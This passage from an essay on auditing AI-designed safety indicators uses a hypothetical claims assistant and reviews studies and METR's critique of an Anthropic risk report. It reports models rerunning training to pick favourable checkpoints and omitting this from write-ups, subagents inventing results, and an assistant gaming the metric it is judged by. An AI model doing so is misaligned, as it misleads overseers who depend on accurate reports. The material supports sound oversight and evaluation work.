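Llama and Gemma are level on average but more than 14 points apart in the worst case, and GLM and Grok swap places in the ranking. Which rule is appropriate depends on the harm. An average suits harm that adds up over many conversations, while the worst case is more relevant when an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies.

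The dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's capability should count against it. With a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = *s*¹⁻ʷ × (100 − *c*)ʷ

For example, a capable model might have *s* = 80 and *c* = 60, and a weaker one *s* = 65 and *c* = 20. If capability doesn't count (*w* = 0), the capable model scores higher, 80 to 65. At *w* = 0.5 it scores lower, 57 to 72, even though neither model's behavior has changed.

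Emmerson and colleagues also relabelled some of their own records. On about 95 responses, two language-model judges agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other (0.78 and 0.79, against 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On manipulation, the judges' agreement with people fell to 0.66 and 0.71, against 0.79 between people. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also refused to score 12 responses. In a separate check, a person compared 96 altered items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. Under the worst-case rule, a single badly altered item can determine the result by supplying the lowest score. These samples are small, but the weaker results on manipulation show why an inspector should ask for relabelling results by type of case as well as overall.

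### Comparing an AI's account with its raw output

The claims assistant reports its results in a few confident sentences, and an inspector who checks only those sentences, and not the output behind them, could be misled. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that this kind of check would have been a mistake in an October 2026 test for the research group Epoch AI. They gave two models 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and asked for a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

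On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. It also slowed training, and when Owen and Bye adjusted for that and excluded improvements from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models had rerun nearly identical training many times so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

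This is the problem of picking the most favourable of many candidates. Rerunning the scoring script wouldn't catch it, because the saved model does get the reported score. Someone would find the inflation only by training the model again from scratch, counting the attempts, or reading the transcripts. Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the models were cheating on purpose or were confused, but the correction is the same either way.

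In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite problem. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the agents' papers. The agents' code reproduced every result with a single script, and the researchers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments when they read the code and logs. The graders still rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

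One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The grader called this "a huge leap". Every number behind the conclusion was reproducible, but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Similarly, an inspector who reran the claims assistant's script and got 4% would have confirmed the number, but not the conclusion "so the risk is low".

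The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers is also a very small sample. Still, the agents' reviewing tools had raised many of the same objections, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Owen and Bye's models may have inflated their results because they had a number to beat. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could write up a negative result, which may have removed much of the incentive to inflate results. Checking also helped in that study. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subordinates' work, and it caught all five cases that Kirgis and colleagues found of a subordinate inventing or misrepresenting a result.

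Outsiders often can't make such checks on published AI results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. Where developers and outsiders both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' entries included none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the collection doesn't cover. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, add that reports often omit the metric or the way the tester phrased the questions, so outsiders can't even write new code from the definition.

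Second measurements are rare too. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs they examined. Of 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same metric, 94 contained results that differed by more than 5%. The 5% threshold does not account for chance variation, and different settings could explain many of the gaps, but a reader who sees only one of the figures cannot tell that the results differ.

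### Records that the system writes or changes

New code and new labels help little if the assistant wrote the records. Suppose a caseworker notices a wrong payment date and asks the assistant to fix it. The assistant produces a new draft, the caseworker approves it, and the assistant logs one draft, approved without changes. Anyone who recomputes the indicator from that log will miss the mistake the caseworker caught.

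The agency should therefore capture the records somewhere the assistant can't write. The claims software can save each draft as it arrives and each decision as a caseworker signs it. The payment system and the mailroom keep their own records, which the inspector can compare with the log. To make later tampering visible, the software can chain the entries together using the same kind of hash that seals a registered plan:

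code for entry *n* = hash of (code for entry *n* − 1, followed by entry *n*)

Altering an old entry changes every code after it. If the software sends the latest code to the inspector each night, an altered log will no longer match the codes the inspector holds. This protects entries only after the software has recorded them, so an entry that was false from the start will still have a valid code.

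An assistant that changes the outcome the inspector uses as the truth is harder to deal with. Suppose the assistant also writes the refusal letters, and a new version explains the right to appeal less clearly. Half as many claimants ask the agency to look again, so caseworkers reopen and change 110 claims instead of 220. The rate falls from 6.2% to 5.1%, although the drafts are no better and the claimants are worse off. Every record is still accurate. A clearer letter would help claimants but raise the rate, making the assistant look worse.

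*Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, a post on a Springer Nature site for researchers, describes this problem in systems that infer people's mental states. A system might predict that someone will withdraw from social life and recommend fewer unfamiliar activities. If the person then withdraws, the system looks accurate, though it may have helped cause the withdrawal. If the prediction had instead prompted effective help, the person might have become more sociable, and the prediction would look wrong. The post is an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It recommends separating three steps that usually happen together: making a prediction, showing it to someone, and acting on it.

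The claims office could do this by assigning claims at random to three groups:

- **Hidden draft:** the software stores the assistant's draft, and the caseworker decides without seeing it.
- **Late draft:** the caseworker records a decision, then sees the draft and may revise the decision.
- **Early draft:** the caseworker sees the draft first, as now.

A panel that doesn't know which group each case came from then decides a sample from each group again. If caseworkers make more mistakes when they see the assistant's draft early than when it is hidden, the assistant is causing mistakes they would not have made on their own, which is almost exactly the risk the inspector wrote down. The late-draft group shows whether the agency could keep the assistant's help and avoid the harm by showing the draft later.

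Even this comparison fails if the assistant affects all three groups. If it decides which medical records to request, some files in every group will lack the same document, and the panel will read the same incomplete files. Caseworkers who use the assistant all day may also start to decide claims the way it does, even when they work alone. The inspector then needs comparison sites, meaning whole offices that work without the assistant.

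Suppose ten offices use it and ten don't, and a panel decides 30 refusals from each office again. It finds that 12% of refusals were wrong with the assistant and 6% without. If the 600 claims were independent, the difference would be 6 percentage points, give or take 4.6. But claims from one office resemble each other, because they share a manager and a local way of working. Statisticians widen the margin by the square root of the *design effect*, where *m* is the number of claims per office and ρ is how strongly claims in the same office correlate:

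design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With *m* = 30 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 2.45 and the margin grows to 7.1 points, so the inspector can't rule out that the assistant makes no difference. Sampling more offices helps more than sampling more claims from each. Taking 10 claims from each of 60 offices would need the same number of decisions but reduce the margin to 5.5 points, which is just enough to rule out no difference.

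The inspector should randomly choose which offices get the assistant, because managers might otherwise give it to their best offices first. If the agency is introducing the assistant gradually anyway, randomizing the order provides offices for comparison with little extra work. The comparison ends once every office has the assistant, unless the agency keeps a few without it.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

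Disability files contain medical histories, and claimants have not agreed to let a second team read them. The four methods differ widely in how much of this information they need. Rerunning or rewriting the code requires claim numbers, decision codes and timestamps, but no diagnoses. Relabelling does require people to read files, but only a few hundred of the 10,000, and they can do so inside the agency's own system under the same duty of confidentiality as caseworkers. Removing names from those files helps protect claimants, but the diagnoses have to stay because the panel needs them to judge the claims.

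If even that is too much, the outside programmer can send the agency a script and get back only the totals. The programmer must then trust the agency to run the script on the complete records, so the inspector should still compare some of those records with the originals.

Replication usually needn't expose trade secrets, even if developers object that it would. Someone rebuilding the override rate needs the drafts and decisions, but not the model's code or training data. Developers have a stronger case for secrecy when the records themselves are sensitive. Kirgis and colleagues published the logs for one of their two experiments but withheld the other's because the human researchers' paper on that question wasn't public yet. Outsiders can therefore recheck only half of the evidence and have to take the rest on trust. Giving a named reviewer access to the withheld records would be a reasonable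 compromise, as long as the reviewer may publish any disagreement.

Even when nothing in the records is confidential, the inspector may want to publish only the method and the totals at first and withhold the individual cases until the agency has retired them, as with any other private test.

The time replication takes limits it more than privacy or secrecy does. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each one took experts days to grade. In the claims office, rewriting the script might take a day, and 299 record checks at ten minutes each take about 50 hours. Relabelling 400 changes might take another week. A full redesign could occupy a team for months, so the agency might pay for one when it first adopts an indicator and again after a major update to the assistant. Every quarter, it might do a recount and check a fresh sample of records.

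The inspector can also try the methods in order of effort, starting with the easiest, and stop once one settles the question. If a recalculation that takes a day to program raises the rate from 4% to 6.2%, the agency can no longer cite the 4% without explaining why a change after sign-off shouldn't count.

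## Deciding how much the indicator may count for

Most indicators pass some checks and fail others. The inspector may have a figure that others can reproduce but measures the wrong thing, or a good measure with a threshold chosen only last week. The agency still has to decide whether to keep the assistant, restrict it or switch it off, so it helps to settle beforehand how much each kind of result may count.

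### A rule with three grades

| Grade | What the overseer may do with a reassuring reading | Checks the indicator must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for further enquiry | Use it to decide where to look next | Someone can state what it counts and from which records |
| Supporting evidence | Weigh it alongside evidence from other sources | It measures the named risk and gives the right answer on known cases; its threshold predates the results; someone else has recomputed it from records the system can't edit |
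| Sufficient evidence | Rest the decision on it | All of the above, plus error rates low enough for the stakes, a separately designed indicator that agrees, a reviewer the developer doesn't control, and an expiry date that hasn't passed |

An indicator gets the highest grade for which it passes every check. A points system would be more flexible, but it would let a designer make up for a poor proxy for the risk with tidy code and complete logs, which are much easier to supply.

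Higher stakes mainly change the error rates an overseer can accept. Suppose again that 70% of systems are safe and the indicator passes all the safe ones. The table shows how many unsafe systems it may also pass, and how many known-faulty cases it must catch, with no misses, for the overseer to be 95% sure it meets that limit.

| Harm from approving an unsafe system, compared with the good from approving a safe one | Confidence needed | Share of unsafe systems that may pass | Known cases to catch |
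|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 90% | 25.9% | 10 |
| 99 times | 99% | 2.36% | 126 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 0.234% | About 1,280 |

An inspector could probably find ten offices where caseworkers plainly approve everything, but nobody has 1,280 AI models known to be capable of causing a catastrophe, so a single indicator will rarely be enough for the most serious risks. Combining indicators helps less when their errors are correlated. Two indicators that each pass 5% of unsafe systems would together pass 0.25% if their errors were independent, but 2.6% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is just over the limit in the middle row.

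The rule is less strict when the stakes are low. Supporting evidence is enough, for example, if the agency only wants to try the assistant in two offices for a month and can reopen every claim afterwards.

### The override rate's grade

The 4% is only a reason to enquire further. A low rate can mean that caseworkers have stopped checking, so the indicator fails the first check for supporting evidence. The inspector may use very low rates to choose which offices to visit, but the agency may not cite them as a reason to keep the assistant.

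Planting mistakes in drafts would provide better evidence. If someone outside the claims office writes the mistakes and counts the corrections, the result could be supporting evidence. With a second measure that agrees, it might be sufficient for keeping the assistant another quarter. It would provide little evidence about whether to let the assistant decide claims without a caseworker.

### Why bad news deserves more weight

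The grades apply to reassuring readings. An alarming one can justify action on weaker evidence, because an indicator that leans towards good news has to overcome that lean to report anything bad. Suppose the assistant's indicator raises an alarm for only 30% of unsafe systems and 2% of safe ones:

- after an alarm, the system is unsafe with probability (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 87%
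- after a reassuring reading, it is safe with probability (0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 77%

The alarm raises the overseer's estimate of danger from 30% to 87%, but the good news raises the estimate of safety only from 70% to 77%.

This depends on false alarms being rare. If the indicator also went off for 20% of safe systems, an alarm would put the probability that the system is dangerous at only 39%. It also fails when the indicator points the wrong way, as the override rate does.

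Sometimes the designer gains from raising an alarm. A developer may be happy to advertise a model as dangerously capable. A claims assistant might report that caseworkers keep spoiling good drafts, which is an argument for relying on the assistant more. Admitting a small fault can also make the rest of a report look candid. But switching the assistant off can itself do harm if thousands of claimants then wait longer. The usual response to an alarm should therefore be a quick independent check, with the assistant paused in the meantime if the possible harm is severe.

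### METR's review of Anthropic's survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, applies this kind of grading to a real indicator. It examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic reasoned that the model couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. The first claim rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees, because the model had become too capable for most of the task scores to be informative.

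The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have picked the same option. If all 16 respondents had put it at 40%, the result would still have been unanimous, and few people would call a 40% chance very low.

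The survey's wording also invited low answers. Staff were told at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Even so, five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

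Following up only the high answers corrects only the mistakes that raise the count. Suppose 20 of 100 employees think a model meets a threshold, and a quarter of all 100 misread the question and give the opposite answer. Then 15 of the 20 say yes, and so do 20 of the other 80. If the company talks to everyone who said yes, the 20 mistaken ones withdraw, but nobody talks to the five who wrongly said no. The final count is 15, which is closer to the true 20 than the original 35 was, but the remaining mistakes can only make it too low. METR classed the follow-ups as a minor issue because it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw. That seems lenient, since the follow-ups covered five answers, almost a third of the actual survey.

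It classed four other problems as significant:

- The answer options could not distinguish a tiny risk from a large one.
- METR's own randomised trials of software developers had made it doubt that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately.
- A model could speed up AI research dramatically without automating all of it, for instance by doing the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.
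- Anthropic gave no explicit argument that automation of AI research would come before dangerous automation in other fields.

The last two concern validity, and no better survey would fix them.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Under the three-grade rule, the survey served only as a prompt for further enquiry.

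Some of that outside evidence could not have existed on the day Anthropic released the model. METR had relied on the same kind of evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents. An overseer who must decide before release has no such record. Uneventful use is also weak evidence about harms that are slow or hidden.

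The fixes METR suggests would take little effort. Future surveys could let people enter any percentage, or at least offer an answer such as "less than 1%". They could also use neutral wording, include more respondents, and report how long each had worked with the model. A larger sample is feasible: for a separate project, METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools.

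The review has limits too. METR read only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep its internal tests out of the public report, and it said it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate the early-warning claim in depth. Anthropic could redact sensitive information under METR's nondisclosure agreement and could veto publication altogether under the terms of the pilot.

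It counts in Anthropic's favour that it redacted nothing and allowed publication of a review in which METR called its evidence inadequate. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have allowed publication if METR had rejected it. If developers vetoed the harshest reviews, the published ones would make risk reports look better than they are. The agreement reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not block them.

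### Who should choose and pay the reviewer

In Gujarat, auditors filed far fewer false reports under a reform that, among other things, stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign a qualified reviewer and pay them from that fund. A developer could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest but could not pick the replacement.

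There are few qualified reviewers to assign. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework that would build an industry of private assessors from scratch, suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier labs. Others prefer a market. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office for a bill she co-sponsored, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that competing verifiers can adapt more quickly than fixed rules, provided that they are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition will help only if verifiers don't compete for the developer's approval, since otherwise the most lenient one wins the contract.

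Government reviewers are not automatically independent either, because the government may run the system they review. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes US federal rules that require agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it afterwards and have an independent reviewer look for gaps in the impact assessment. But that reviewer works inside the same agency. Resources are also short. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time employees dedicated to evaluation.

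A reviewer also needs access, which a buyer can sign away by accident. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly accepted a software licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product, but got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. The claims agency should make sure its own contract lets outsiders plant mistakes, keep copies of the drafts and publish what they find.

Developers can offer better terms than the May review had. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see non-public evidence. The companies decided which of that evidence METR could disclose, but METR says they had no editorial control. Such reviews still depend on an invitation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, may request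 an external review of the company's risk reports, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

### What the rules require

The EU has the most detailed terms, in a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable, include at least one the model hasn't reached, and come with a safety margin. The developer also appoints the outside evaluators, who should get enough time (at least 20 business days for most tests) and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

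A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

After release, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access and publish the criteria for selecting them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay their findings by at most 30 business days. A general veto would be hard to reconcile with these terms.

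Two of the reporting duties are directly relevant to self-designed indicators. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", so the office should learn when a system has helped to test itself. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to see what a test looks like but not to check its scoring. If 10% of the scores were wrong, all five samples would have correct scores 59% of the time.

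The US has no comparable federal law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In Congress, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals as of December 4. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

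- The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with Jay Obernolte in July and has since revised, is the least prescriptive. The July version required independent audits of the largest developers.
- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, which would let developers choose who audits them.

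There is also disagreement over who should write the standards. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

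### Will risk reports get worse before they get better?

Models already help to run the tests behind developers' risk reports and to review the drafts. The quality of the reports could fall for a while as that help improves, because people check a colleague's work less once it is usually right. With invented figures for a report that makes 100 claims:

| Model's skill at the work | Wrong claims in its draft | Share that staff catch | Wrong claims published |
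|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 40 | 95% | 2 |
| Passable | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

The passable model does the most damage, for the same reason that the inspector worries about caseworkers.

Other pressures have the same effect. If models improve faster, outsiders will have less time to examine each report before the next model arrives. More of the evidence may be secret. The more dangerous a model is, the more its developer could lose by saying so. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that today's methods largely work but depend on properties of current models that are likely to erode, such as reasoning in readable text. Developers don't routinely track many of those properties, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

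The case for optimism is that checking takes little human effort with AI help. Models can read every transcript of an audit, rerun each test under varied conditions and rebuild the analysis from raw records. Outsiders could do the same if developers gave them equally good models. Governments and rivals will also have more reason to scrutinise the reports as the risks grow, which encourages developers to take more care.

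Both forecasts may be right about different parts of a report. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied wrote code that reproduced every number, then drew a conclusion the numbers didn't support. Calculation and replication will probably improve before the choice of measure and the final inference do. In the meantime, reports could look more rigorous while their weakest steps stay the same. A developer could test for this by planting errors in a draft report and counting how many its staff catch before publication.

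Outsiders can only find faults in what a developer publishes. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey because Anthropic disclosed it. If an overseer treats a flawed report more harshly than a missing one, every developer has a reason to publish less.

### Expiry dates

Even a top-graded indicator shouldn't keep its grade indefinitely. Suppose a new test passes every safe system and 5% of unsafe ones, and each update to the system raises the share of unsafe systems that pass by ten percentage points as training adapts to the test. If 70% of systems are safe, a pass at first gives 98% confidence that a system is safe, then 94%, 90% and, after the third update, 87%. An overseer who needs 90% confidence should retire the test before the third update, even though its results look the same.

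Nobody knows the rate of decay in advance, so the essay on the measurement trap in Issues in Science and Technology proposes sunset clauses, under which a benchmark expires unless someone periodically shows that it still measures what it should. It lists warning signs that should prompt an earlier review: scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top systems that become hard to tell apart, gains that don't show up in real use, and test questions that leak into training data. It also recommends using several evaluators with different incentives, who should study why a measure failed before replacing it.

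The EU code has a similar requirement for a developer's whole safety case. A developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and revise its report if one of them occurs. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

For the claims office, the planted-mistake test might expire after a year, after any major update to the assistant, or as soon as caseworkers learn to spot the planted drafts. The inspector should arrange a replacement well before then. Anthropic, for example, did not yet have an equally firm replacement when its task scores stopped being informative.

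Letting the assistant propose a replacement indicator every year, however, would give it repeated chances to find a flattering one. The inspector should choose the replacement and run the old and new indicators side by side for at least a quarter. Suppose caseworkers correct 20% of the planted mistakes on the old test and 35% on the new one in the same quarter. The 15-point gap then comes from the difference between the tests, so the agency can't report it as progress.

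Agreement with the old indicator isn't enough to approve the new one. The Hubble telescope's misshapen main mirror passed its tests before the 1990 launch because the instruments that checked it were out of calibration and there was no effective independent cross-check. If the old planted mistakes were all easy to spot, a new set that gives the same result may be just as easy. Before the new indicator replaces the old one, a panel should decide some real claims again without seeing either indicator's result.
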